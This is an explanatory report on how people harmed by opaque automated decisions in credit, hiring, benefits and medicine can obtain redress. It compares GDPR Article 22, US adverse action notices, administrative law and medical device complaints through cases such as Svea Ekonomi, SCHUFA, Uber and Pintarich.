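# Redress for people harmed by automated decisions they cannot see or explain

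## Redress and the four legal systems compared

Redress is what a person can do and obtain after a wrong or harmful decision. Lenders, welfare agencies, employers and hospitals now use software to make or shape many decisions, and the people affected may not know that software was involved or why the decision came out as it did. Most legal means of redress predate this software and rest on the assumption that someone notices the harm, can tell who caused it and can argue against it.

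In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online, and the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused him a loan. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that when he asked for reasons, the company first said its decision required no justification, then that it had relied on a rating from an outside scoring service, whose statistical methods did not consider an individual applicant's creditworthiness. He petitioned the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a public official who investigated for more than a year. The man had no payment defaults in Svea Ekonomi's records or the national credit file, and nobody had looked at his income. The system had therefore scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, giving fewer points to groups in which bad credit records were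 more common. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

Attempts at a settlement failed, and the ombudsman took the case to Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce the ban. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a Finnish regulator's release that the European Data Protection Board republished, dates the decision to 21 March 2018. The company said it would appeal but did not.

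### The steps of redress

Correcting a harm of this kind takes six steps. The person has to learn of the decision, get reasons for it, find evidence that it was wrong, get a review, get a remedy, and see the cause fixed so that the next applicant does not face the same error. NHeLP's *Fairness in Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a page by a US health-law advocacy group, has a shorter version of this list, in which benefits claimants should be able to identify that a system played a part, what the error was, and how to remedy it.

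The first step was easy for the Finnish applicant, because a refusal at an online checkout is hard to miss. Getting reasons, evidence and a review took him two years and eight months and the help of an official with powers to investigate. The remedy appears to have done little for him, since AlgorithmWatch mentions neither a loan nor compensation, and a conditional fine is not paid to the applicant. Svea Ekonomi had to stop the practice that caused the harm, but the ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, said in a statement on the site of Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, that other creditors used similar scoring without assessing anyone's solvency individually. The steps need not come in strict order. The applicant complained when he had little or no evidence, and the ombudsman gathered it afterwards.

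Three parties recur in cases like his. The affected person is the one about whom the decision is made, or whom it harms. The deployer is the bank, agency, employer or hospital that uses the system, here Svea Ekonomi. The developer is the organisation that built it, here the outside firm that supplied the score. Sometimes one organisation is both deployer and developer. *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, an account by Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP), describes a Berlin bank that itself defined the criteria and rules for the algorithm that refused a customer a credit card. The affected person usually deals only with the deployer. The Finnish applicant wrote to Svea Ekonomi, and the tribunal's order bound Svea Ekonomi, while the firm whose score led to his refusal is mentioned only as an unnamed supplier. A patient whose scan was read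 by software is in much the same position, because she knows the hospital but not the software's maker.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

Most injuries never reach a tribunal. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), a well-known account in the sociology of law of where they drop out, divides the early stages of a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is saying to oneself that an experience was injurious. Blaming turns the injury into a grievance, as the person attributes it to someone else's fault and believes that something might be done about it, however unlikely. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. A dispute begins only when the other side rejects the claim in whole or in part, and a delay that the claimant takes for resistance counts as rejection.

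Felstiner and colleagues illustrate naming with asbestosis. For years shipyard workers assumed that a decade of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, and the condition became a ground for compensation only when they stopped assuming this. The researchers hold that only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes, that most of the others drop out early, and that naming may be the critical point. They concluded that small claims courts and fee waivers help people who already have a dispute, so these reforms may widen inequality if it has already kept other people from reaching that stage. The same objection applies to an appeal procedure for automated decisions when the people it is meant for do not know that a decision exists.

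A person harmed by an unseen decision cannot name the injury, so blaming and claiming never start. The shipyard worker could at least feel that breathing was hard. A job applicant whom a model ranks at the bottom hears nothing, just as she would if a careful reader had preferred somebody else, so she has no experience to call an injury. Someone who sees the outcome but not the software behind it can name the injury, but may blame a clerk, bad luck or herself.

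Gules-Guctas (2023), in *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems*, applied this scheme to automated decisions about public benefits in the United States, using interviews, court opinions, depositions and expert reports. Claimants saw the automated result as an anomaly because it did not fit earlier decisions about them. They found it much harder to work out what had gone wrong, because they got no explanation or could not understand the one they got, and the agency hearings where they might have asked proved futile. Whether a harm became a lawsuit depended on the claimant's persistence and on whether the law offered a claim for unfair procedure. If people notice errors by comparing a decision with earlier ones, first-time applicants are worse placed to notice them because they have no earlier decision to compare.

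The German credit cases fit that reading. The Berlin customer doubted his refusal because he had a good credit score and a high regular income. In Hamburg, several customers with good credit standing asked why a company's automated system had rejected their card applications, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a release by the city's data protection commissioner. People with weaker credit records who were refused because of the same kind of error would probably have thought they deserved it. Nobody knows how many such people there are. Banks and online retailers estimated that about 6 percent of all credit refusals are unjustified, in a German study summarised in institut für finanzdienstleistungen's *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024), but they were judging their own refusals. A proper count is difficult because, as Felstiner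 and colleagues had already seen, asking people whether they have suffered an injury changes whether they think so.

### Contestation, recourse and justification

People who have identified an injury and someone to blame for it may still want different things from the deployer. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes between wanting to overturn a decision, wanting to do better next time, and asking whether anyone should be using the model at all.

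Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong and asking for it to be reviewed or revoked. Huang and Grote define contestability, the condition that makes this possible, as the provision of information that a person "can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They use revocation as shorthand for a range of responses, including correction, reconsideration and a rerun of the procedure. Their standard for the information is fairly low. It has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review but not necessarily enough to overturn the decision. The Finnish case suggests that this standard is right. The applicant had a refusal and two poor answers when he went to the ombudsman, and he could hardly have reconstructed the scoring of Swedish speakers on his own.

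Recourse is changing one's own circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently. In Huang and Grote's example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, and looks for one. She and the deployer are cooperating, because she assumes the model assessed her properly. A person who contests a decision assumes the assessment was flawed, and the deployer may lose trust or incur liability if she is right.

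Confusing the two can cost people money. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank's automated system refuses her a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. If the ratio is correct, paying off debt is sensible recourse. But the bank may have made a clerical error, used the wrong formula or kept outdated figures, in which case the same advice would have her rearrange her finances because of the bank's mistake. The useful facts also tend to differ, since recourse needs features that a person can change, while a discrimination complaint depends on features that she mostly cannot. The fact that a woman would have got the loan was no help to the Finnish applicant as advice, but the tribunal gave it great weight as evidence.

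Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, draw the same distinction according to whether the borrower would have repaid the loan. In recourse, she accepts that she would not have and tries to change both that and the decision, while in contestation she maintains that she would have. They hold deployers to the deployers' own aims, such as lending to people who will repay, arguing that most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court. This is practical, but it leaves out part of what the law protects. The Finnish tribunal ruled against the company because it had based its decision on the man's gender, language, age and address, and did not have to find that he would have repaid.

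Justification, in Huang and Grote's sense, concerns whether a model is reliable and rests on legitimate considerations when used for everyone it might be used to assess. Developers and deployers have to answer these questions, with experts to test the model, whereas in contestation the affected person has to detect the error. Even if the model's general use is justified, an individual decision may be wrong, since a model that is right about 95 people in 100 is still wrong about five.

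Huang and Grote deliberately define contestability narrowly. They reject the broader definition used by Alfrink and colleagues, which also includes protection against illegitimate and unaccountable systems. The narrow definition makes clear what information a given person needs. But Huang and Grote acknowledge that it simplifies by assuming the decision is fully automated, when in many fields a person makes the final decision. The line between contestation and justification is also harder to maintain in a tribunal than in theory. In one case, a man contested a single refusal, and the outcome was a ban on the practice behind it.

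### Four legal systems

How far a person gets through the six steps depends heavily on which body of law applies. The four compared here developed separately, for different purposes, and none covers all six steps.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, covers decisions made about individuals by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects, a test that has been much litigated. It applies to any organisation, public or private, that makes such decisions, which in practice is the deployer. Where a contract or the person's consent permits the decision, she has the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the outcome. Another article entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2019, after a complaint about an upper age limit, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman treated Svea Ekonomi's online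 credit service as an Article 22 decision and ordered the company to explain its logic to the complainant. German authorities have imposed fines. BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024) reports that a Berlin bank paid 300,000 euros for refusing to give a customer comprehensible reasons, and a company in Hamburg was fined 492,000 euros. Neither authority mentions a new decision for the people rejected by the software.

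US credit law covers a narrower field, but it applies whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit or worsens the terms of an existing account must send the applicant or borrower an adverse action notice. The notice must either give the principal reasons for the decision or tell the person that she may ask for them. Svea Ekonomi's first reply, that it owed no justification, would have broken this rule. The rule chiefly gives people a right to know the reasons, which may help them spot an error or improve their chances next time. It does not oblige the lender to reconsider the application.

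Administrative law protects people against public authorities and applies when an authority makes a decision, such as cutting a disability benefit. Details vary by country, but the person can typically expect notice, reasons, some chance to be heard, and an appeal to a tribunal or court that can set the decision aside. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the British charity Child Poverty Action Group, assesses the handling of disputes over universal credit, the main UK working-age benefit, against standards of transparency, procedural fairness and lawfulness. In the United States the corresponding guarantee is due process, which claimants have invoked in court. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, analyses 71 court dockets from such cases, covering disability, unemployment and nutrition benefits. Automation strains these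 guarantees. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points to outputs without comprehensible explanations and records too thin for a court to examine. Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, argues that doctrines designed to restrain human officials are not enough on their own to govern automated systems.

Medical device complaints exist to make devices safer, not to compensate patients. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a device. A patient, clinician or hospital that suspects that it caused harm or malfunctioned can complain to the manufacturer, which is the developer. The manufacturer has to assess the complaint and, in serious cases, send the regulator an adverse event report. An investigation, correction or recall may follow, but the injured patient may get nothing from it. She has to bring a separate claim for compensation, usually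 against the manufacturer or the hospital.

| Legal system | Protects | Against | What starts it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | People about whom software alone decides | The deployer, public or private | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a say, and the right to contest |
| US adverse action notices | Credit applicants and borrowers | The lender | A refusal or worsening of credit, by human or machine | The principal reasons, or the right to ask for them |
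| Administrative law | People subject to official decisions | The public authority | An official decision, such as a benefit cut | Notice, reasons, a hearing and an appeal, in forms that vary by country |
| Medical device complaints | Patients as a group | The manufacturer | Suspected harm or malfunction | Investigation and possible correction of the device, without compensation |

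## When a computer's output counts as a decision

A person can use the rights in these four legal systems only after a decision has been made, and software makes it hard to identify which step was the decision. One firm calculates a number, another firm acts on it, and a letter goes out that perhaps nobody has read. The step that counts as the decision determines who owes the affected person an explanation or a review, and sometimes whether anyone does.

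### The elements of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions, namely those that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such processing includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her health, work performance or finances, from her data. A case must meet every one of the article's conditions, so a deployer can escape it by showing that there was no decision, that a human took part in the decision, or that its effects were not significant enough.

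The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention, and says a decision may include a "measure". This wording suggests that the term covers more than formal rulings, but it does not settle whether an intermediate result, such as a score, counts.

Deployers most often dispute the word "solely". Taken literally, it would let a bank avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, rejected that reading in guidelines it revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. If an employee routinely applies a computer's profiles without influencing the outcome, the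 decision is still solely automated.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status, such as the loss of a social benefit or the cancellation of a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the Working Party applied it to decisions about credit, jobs, health services and university places. It thought most targeted advertising would not qualify, but that repeatedly showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone known to be in financial difficulty might.

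A decision that meets the whole definition is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards of its own, which may differ. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

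Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22(1) was a prohibition or a right that each person had to invoke. People who do not know that software made a decision about them cannot invoke a right against it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in its first judgment on the article, holding that Article 22(1) in principle prohibits the decisions it covers, whether or not the affected person objects.

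### SCHUFA and the status of a score

That judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German credit information agency that does not lend money but supplies lenders with scores. Each score is the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments, calculated from the record of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused credit to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, on the basis of such a score. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that OQ then asked SCHUFA for information about the logic behind the score and for the erasure of data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* summarises SCHUFA's more basic defence, which was that it had not made a decision because the bank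 was responsible for accepting or rejecting the application.

The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ challenged that refusal in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that "decision" has a broad meaning, which can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was plainly automated profiling. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding that a low score leads the bank to refuse the applicant "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affected the applicant before anyone at the bank had looked at the file.

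The court also closed a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring agency would not have to explain the logic involved to the applicant. The bank might have to, but it generally would not have the information. And if a bank employee had taken a real part in the refusal, there might be no solely automated decision at all, and Article 22 would give the applicant no rights against either firm. The Finnish applicant came close to this position when Svea Ekonomi told him that it had relied on an outside rating.

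After the ruling, the agencies needed one of the three exceptions. The contract exception fits them awkwardly, since their contracts are with lenders, and few people have explicitly consented to an automated decision by a credit agency. The remaining exception was national law, but the CJEU doubted whether Germany's statutory provision on scoring was adequate. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the case went back to Wiesbaden for a ruling on that point. According to Helbing, national law is not allowed to settle in advance the balance between the agency's interests and the individual's.

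SCHUFA's argument that the bank makes the decision fits ordinary speech, in which a credit score is advice to a lender. Under the CJEU's ruling, however, the legal status of a score depends on how the lender uses it. One bank may refuse everyone below a fixed threshold, while another considers the same score alongside income and a conversation with the applicant. The agency has made a decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second, but it may not know how each bank uses the score, and the applicant is even less likely to know. A lender could also rewrite its policy to call the score one factor among several without changing how many people it refuses.

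A more serious weakness for redress is that the agency cannot grant the loan. The judgment gives OQ rights against the agency, which can explain her score. She can contest the score and ask the agency for human intervention, and a corrected score may help with her next application. But if a bank employee took a real part in the refusal, the bank's own decision remains outside Article 22, and the bank has no duty under that article to reconsider it.

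The ruling's reach beyond credit is unsettled. Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, take it to cover steps that merely prepare for a decision. Hamburg's data protection commissioner went further on the day of the judgment. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, the commissioner thought that suggestions from AI systems could themselves count as decisions if they play a significant role in the process. That would cover much of the software that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims. The judgment only partly supports this view, because playing a significant role is a weaker test than leading to refusal in almost all cases.

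### Uber, Ola and the human in the process

SCHUFA involved two firms. When one firm runs the software and employs the people who check its output, the dispute is about whether those people played any part in the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this question on 4 April 2023 in drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud. It said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that staff in a specialist team then made the decision. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it and described the human intervention as not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had failed to show what the staff contributed or how qualified they were, and had not heard the drivers before closing their accounts. The drivers lost their income from the app, so the effect was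 clearly significant.

The drivers had also asked both companies to explain how their software managed them. On these requests, the appeal court applied Article 22 to more routine outputs, including ride allocation and fare setting, and to the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles that Ola kept. The lower court had thought that ride allocation affected drivers too little for Article 22 to apply. A single allocation matters very little, since another passenger will be along in a few minutes, but together the allocations determine what a driver earns. A test applied to each output separately would miss this kind of harm.

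As the Working Party had recommended, the Amsterdam judges looked at the substance of the human role, and they found it too limited. The drawback for drivers is that they have to find out what happened inside the company before they can know whether Article 22 applies. A firm that gives its reviewers more time and authority takes its decisions outside the article, which is defensible if the reviewers are good at the job and much less so if they are not. The sums at stake have since grown, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a fine of 825 million euros against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

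### Credit, government and medicine

US credit law applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so nobody has to prove that a human was absent. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, adverse action means refusing credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested, revoking it, or changing the terms of an existing arrangement. The bank's refusal to lend to OQ would clearly have been adverse action.

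The definition of adverse action also excludes some decisions that leave people worse off. If an applicant accepts a lender's counteroffer, there is usually no adverse action, even if the loan is smaller or more expensive than the one she asked for. Separate rules may still require a notice when a lender sets worse terms because of a credit report. Worsening the terms of an existing account does not count if the lender does the same to substantially all accounts of that class. Someone who never applied because an algorithm did not show her the offer is not covered either, since she made no request for the lender to refuse.

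Redress under administrative law usually depends on a decision by a public authority, and until recently courts had little reason to ask whether anyone had made one. That question proved awkward in the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office sent a taxpayer with a large debt a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, described there as including interest. He paid on time, but the office then told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed the interest. An official had entered information into a template system that generated the letter, and had not read the letter before it was sent.

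Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court held that the office had never made a decision to waive the interest. They said a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the letter was only the second. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision could not stay fixed while authorities increasingly made decisions without human thought, and that people should be able to rely on what an authority told them.

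In EU law, Article 22 gives people special protection when no human is involved in a decision, but under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, the absence of a human may mean that there is no decision to review. The case does not go quite that far, because the tax office had not designed its template system to decide anything and the official had not made up his mind about the interest. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision, as the Migration Act does for certain visa matters. Where no such provision exists, an agency could try to disown what its software sent. This may do the most harm to someone who has already acted on a favourable letter.

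Australian courts have also generally reserved the word "decision" for a final outcome, or at least a step that settles a point on the way to one. A risk score that a welfare agency uses to choose whom to investigate would often not qualify. Under SCHUFA, by contrast, a preparatory number counts as a decision if enough depends on it.

Medical device law does not require the software to have made a decision. A patient can complain of suspected harm or malfunction even if a doctor had the final word, provided the software is a medical device. In the United States, Congress in 2016 excluded some software that gives recommendations to doctors, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and is not meant to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses scans still counts as a device. The CJEU took a broad view in 2017, when it held that software that checks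 prescriptions for contraindications can be a medical device even though it does not act on the patient's body.

Reliance therefore matters here too, but the American exclusion depends on what the developer intended and what the doctor is able to check, whereas in SCHUFA the court looked at what lenders actually did with a score. The software may still fall outside the device rules even if a busy doctor accepts every recommendation without checking any. Unless a court extends SCHUFA to clinical advice on which doctors draw strongly, Article 22 will not often help the patient, because a doctor's judgement normally means that the decision is not solely automated.

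### A hiring score as a consumer report

American employment law gives job applicants no general right to know why software ranked them at the bottom. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, two applicants are trying to fill this gap with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law regulating firms that compile reports about people for lenders, employers and others. If Eightfold's scores are "consumer reports" under the Act, applicants would have a right to see them and dispute errors.

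Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, which supplies large employers with software that assesses candidates, in a California state court on 20 January 2026. They allege that the software labels people as, for example, a "team player" or an "introvert" before any human has reviewed their applications (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). The complaint describes match scores from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, according to AI CERTs, a training company. The plaintiffs call these scores "hidden credit reports" (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*). They rely on California statutes as well as the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), and are seeking damages for a national class (Fox Rothschild, *When AI Meets the FCRA*, 2026).

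The Act's wording helps the plaintiffs. It defines a consumer report as a communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on, among other things, a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, and that someone uses or expects to use as a factor in deciding on credit, insurance or employment. A prediction that somebody is an introvert, sold to an employer, looks much like a consumer report. Because the score only has to be a factor, the plaintiffs would not need to show that employers drew strongly on it, whereas OQ had to show that the lender did.

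Eightfold has two arguments that may be harder to overcome. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, a law firm's commentary, cites an exemption for information about dealings between the person and whoever makes the report, and the argument that a software vendor does not assemble or evaluate information in order to supply it to third parties. Both seem strongest if Eightfold only processes what the applicant sent to the employer, because it then resembles a tool the employer operates. They are weaker if the company gathers data from elsewhere, as the plaintiffs allege. The case may well depend on where the data came from, which the applicants could not see when they applied.

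A win would bring applicants' scores under the rules for consumer reports. An employer has to warn an applicant before rejecting her because of such a report and, as Fisher Phillips explain, send her an adverse action notice afterwards. She would learn that a score existed and who had produced it, and could ask the producer to investigate errors. But the Act would not entitle her to a new decision on the job, so her right would be closer to OQ's right against SCHUFA than to a right of appeal.

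Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California on 2 March 2026 and had until 20 April to ask the court to dismiss the claims. On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still listed the case as a test of whether AI scoring triggers the Act's duties. Employers and the people their software has scored therefore have no settled answer.

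### Changing the definition

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as courts work out what it means. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law published on 19 November 2025. Article 22 currently opens with a person's right not to be subject to an automated decision. The proposal would replace that opening with a rule that such a decision may be based solely on automated processing only if one of the three exceptions applies. This would change less than the new wording suggests, because the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

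The change to the contract exception would have more effect. At present, a deployer has to show that automating the decision is necessary for the contract, and the Working Party considered it unnecessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A bank that could have a loan officer review applications therefore has a weak case for using the exception. Under the proposal, the exception would apply even if a human could have taken the decision, so online lenders and retailers could rely on it much more easily. The safeguards, including the right to contest, would remain, so the change would affect how many decisions software may take more than what people can do about them afterwards.

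The member states at first seemed to resist the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council compromise because it appeared to drop them. But the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text dated 22 June, has a new version of the article. It undoes the symbolic change by restoring the "right not to be subject" wording, but the practical change remains, because the preamble still provides that the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent a deployer from automating it.

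The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary for a privacy professionals' association, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The June text is therefore a better guide than the early compromise to the member states' thinking on automated decisions, though it does not prove what they finally agreed.

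None of this is law yet, so the present Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, and Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments in the Parliament. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, although EU leaders had wanted agreement before the end of 2026.

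The United Kingdom has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles that took effect in February 2026. For most significant automated decisions, deployers no longer need one of the three exceptions. They can generally rely on any ordinary legal ground for using personal data except the new ground of recognised legitimate interests, though tighter restrictions still apply to sensitive data. In return, deployers must give people information about significant automated decisions and offer much the same safeguards as the EU article. These safeguards also cover decisions authorised by statute, whereas the EU article leaves the safeguards for such decisions to the statute itself.

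The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. That could help an applicant in OQ's position to argue that a bank employee who followed a score was not meaningfully involved. If she succeeded, she would have a claim against the bank, which can lend to her. But British courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, which was decided after the UK left the EU, so the agency that produced the score may be able to argue again that it made no decision. Ministers can also make regulations that change what counts as meaningful involvement, without a new Act.

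## How people learn that an automated decision was made

A person has to know about a decision before she can do anything about it. Notice is the information that the law requires someone to give her for that purpose. A full notice would tell her that a decision has been made about her, that software made or shaped it, and that she can challenge it. Few laws require all three. A person who has only a privacy policy that mentions automated decisions may never find out that one of them went against her.

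### Notice in the four legal systems

The GDPR's disclosure rules for automated decisions mainly cover the software. Articles 13 and 14 require a deployer to disclose that it makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, with meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. It must do this when it collects data from the person. If the data come from elsewhere, it has at most a month, and less if it contacts her or passes the data on sooner. Article 15 entitles her to the same information on request, normally within a month.

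Deployers usually meet the first two duties in a privacy policy, long before any decision. None of the three articles requires a message when the decision is made. An online shop could disclose its automated credit checks in March, lower a customer's limit in June without telling the customer, and still comply with all three. The deployer must also mention certain rights, such as access, correction and complaint to a regulator, but not the right to contest an automated decision. Because the duty to disclose automated decision-making is tied to Article 22, a deployer that believes its staff play a real part in decisions will conclude that it has none to disclose. Uber held that belief about its own decisions, and its drivers had to go to court to dispute it.

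US credit law focuses on notifying people of the decision. A lender must tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must tell an existing account holder within 30 days of a decision that worsens the account. If the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant does not accept it, the lender has 90 days from the offer to give notice. If the notice states only that the applicant has a right to ask for reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask, and the lender must supply the reasons within 30 days of the request.

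The adverse action notice gives reasons, but the lender does not have to mention that a model produced them. One of the sample forms in the federal regulation refers to a credit scoring system, but lenders are free to use a different form. An applicant may read that her income was insufficient without knowing whether a loan officer or a model decided that. She can check the income figure the lender used, so not knowing hardly matters if that figure is wrong, but it matters more if the figure is right and the model is wrong. When the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the score, the name of the agency and a statement of her right to dispute inaccurate data.

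The constitutional guarantee of due process requires American public authorities to give notice. The Supreme Court held in *Mullane* (1950) that notice must be reasonably calculated to reach people and give them a chance to object. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it required welfare agencies to give notice, with reasons, and a hearing before they stop someone's payments. Under *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), when a letter comes back unclaimed, the state must take further reasonable steps if any are practicable. Due process therefore requires notice of the decision and a chance to challenge it before the loss, but it has not traditionally required an authority to disclose that it used a computer. French law requires an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm to say so in the decision, and since July 2020 a solely automated decision without that statement has been void.

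Patients are usually told the least. The manufacturer's instructions and warnings go to the clinic, and neither American nor European device law obliges a doctor to tell a patient that software read her scan. The EU requires hospitals to give people with implants a card identifying the device, but it requires no such card for diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled devices, which helps only patients who already know the product's name. Some jurisdictions do require disclosure. Texas, for example, has required practitioners since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

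### Newer duties to disclose the software

Legislators have begun to require disclosure of the software even when a person makes the final decision. The broadest example is Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act, which requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. These include systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. Article 26(11) does not cover diagnostic devices, which are also high-risk, because the Act classes them as regulated products rather than Annex III systems.

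The high-risk rules for deployers were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. These amendments are separate from the pending proposal on Article 22. The EU published them on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July as the date they took effect. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

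California's new privacy regulations apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business must give notice before or when it collects the data that its software will process. The notice must cover the right to opt out, the kinds of data that affect the output, and what part any human plays. This is much more than a European privacy policy usually offers, but the rules apply only to businesses above certain sizes, and only if the software makes a significant decision without human involvement. Involvement counts if the reviewer understands the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the result. People can get details of the decision afterwards on request.

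A separate Californian law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to dismiss or discipline workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 but signed this one on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If an employer relies primarily on an automated system, a human must corroborate the result with other information, and the worker must receive a written notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *California bans AI-only firing decisions with No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC, the notice states that the employer primarily used AI, what data about the worker the system used, and whom to contact for a further explanation. SB 947 does not cover job applicants, who are less likely to know that anything happened.

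Colorado comes closest to requiring all three facts. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, with a narrower law that applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a deployer to give notice before it uses software that will materially influence a decision about, for example, a job, a loan, housing or public benefits. A prominent link or posting is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and explain how to correct data and ask for human review. The person can also ask for the name of the system and its developer, whereas the Finnish applicant got no such information about the firm that scored him.

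The Colorado law also fills the gap in the credit notice. A lender can use its federal notice to comply only if that notice also meets the state's requirements, and the law suggests adding a brief statement that software materially influenced the decision. The law requires less disclosure in health care. It exempts devices under FDA oversight, and most health providers owe patients only a general notice, which may be included with other paperwork, that they use advanced technologies.

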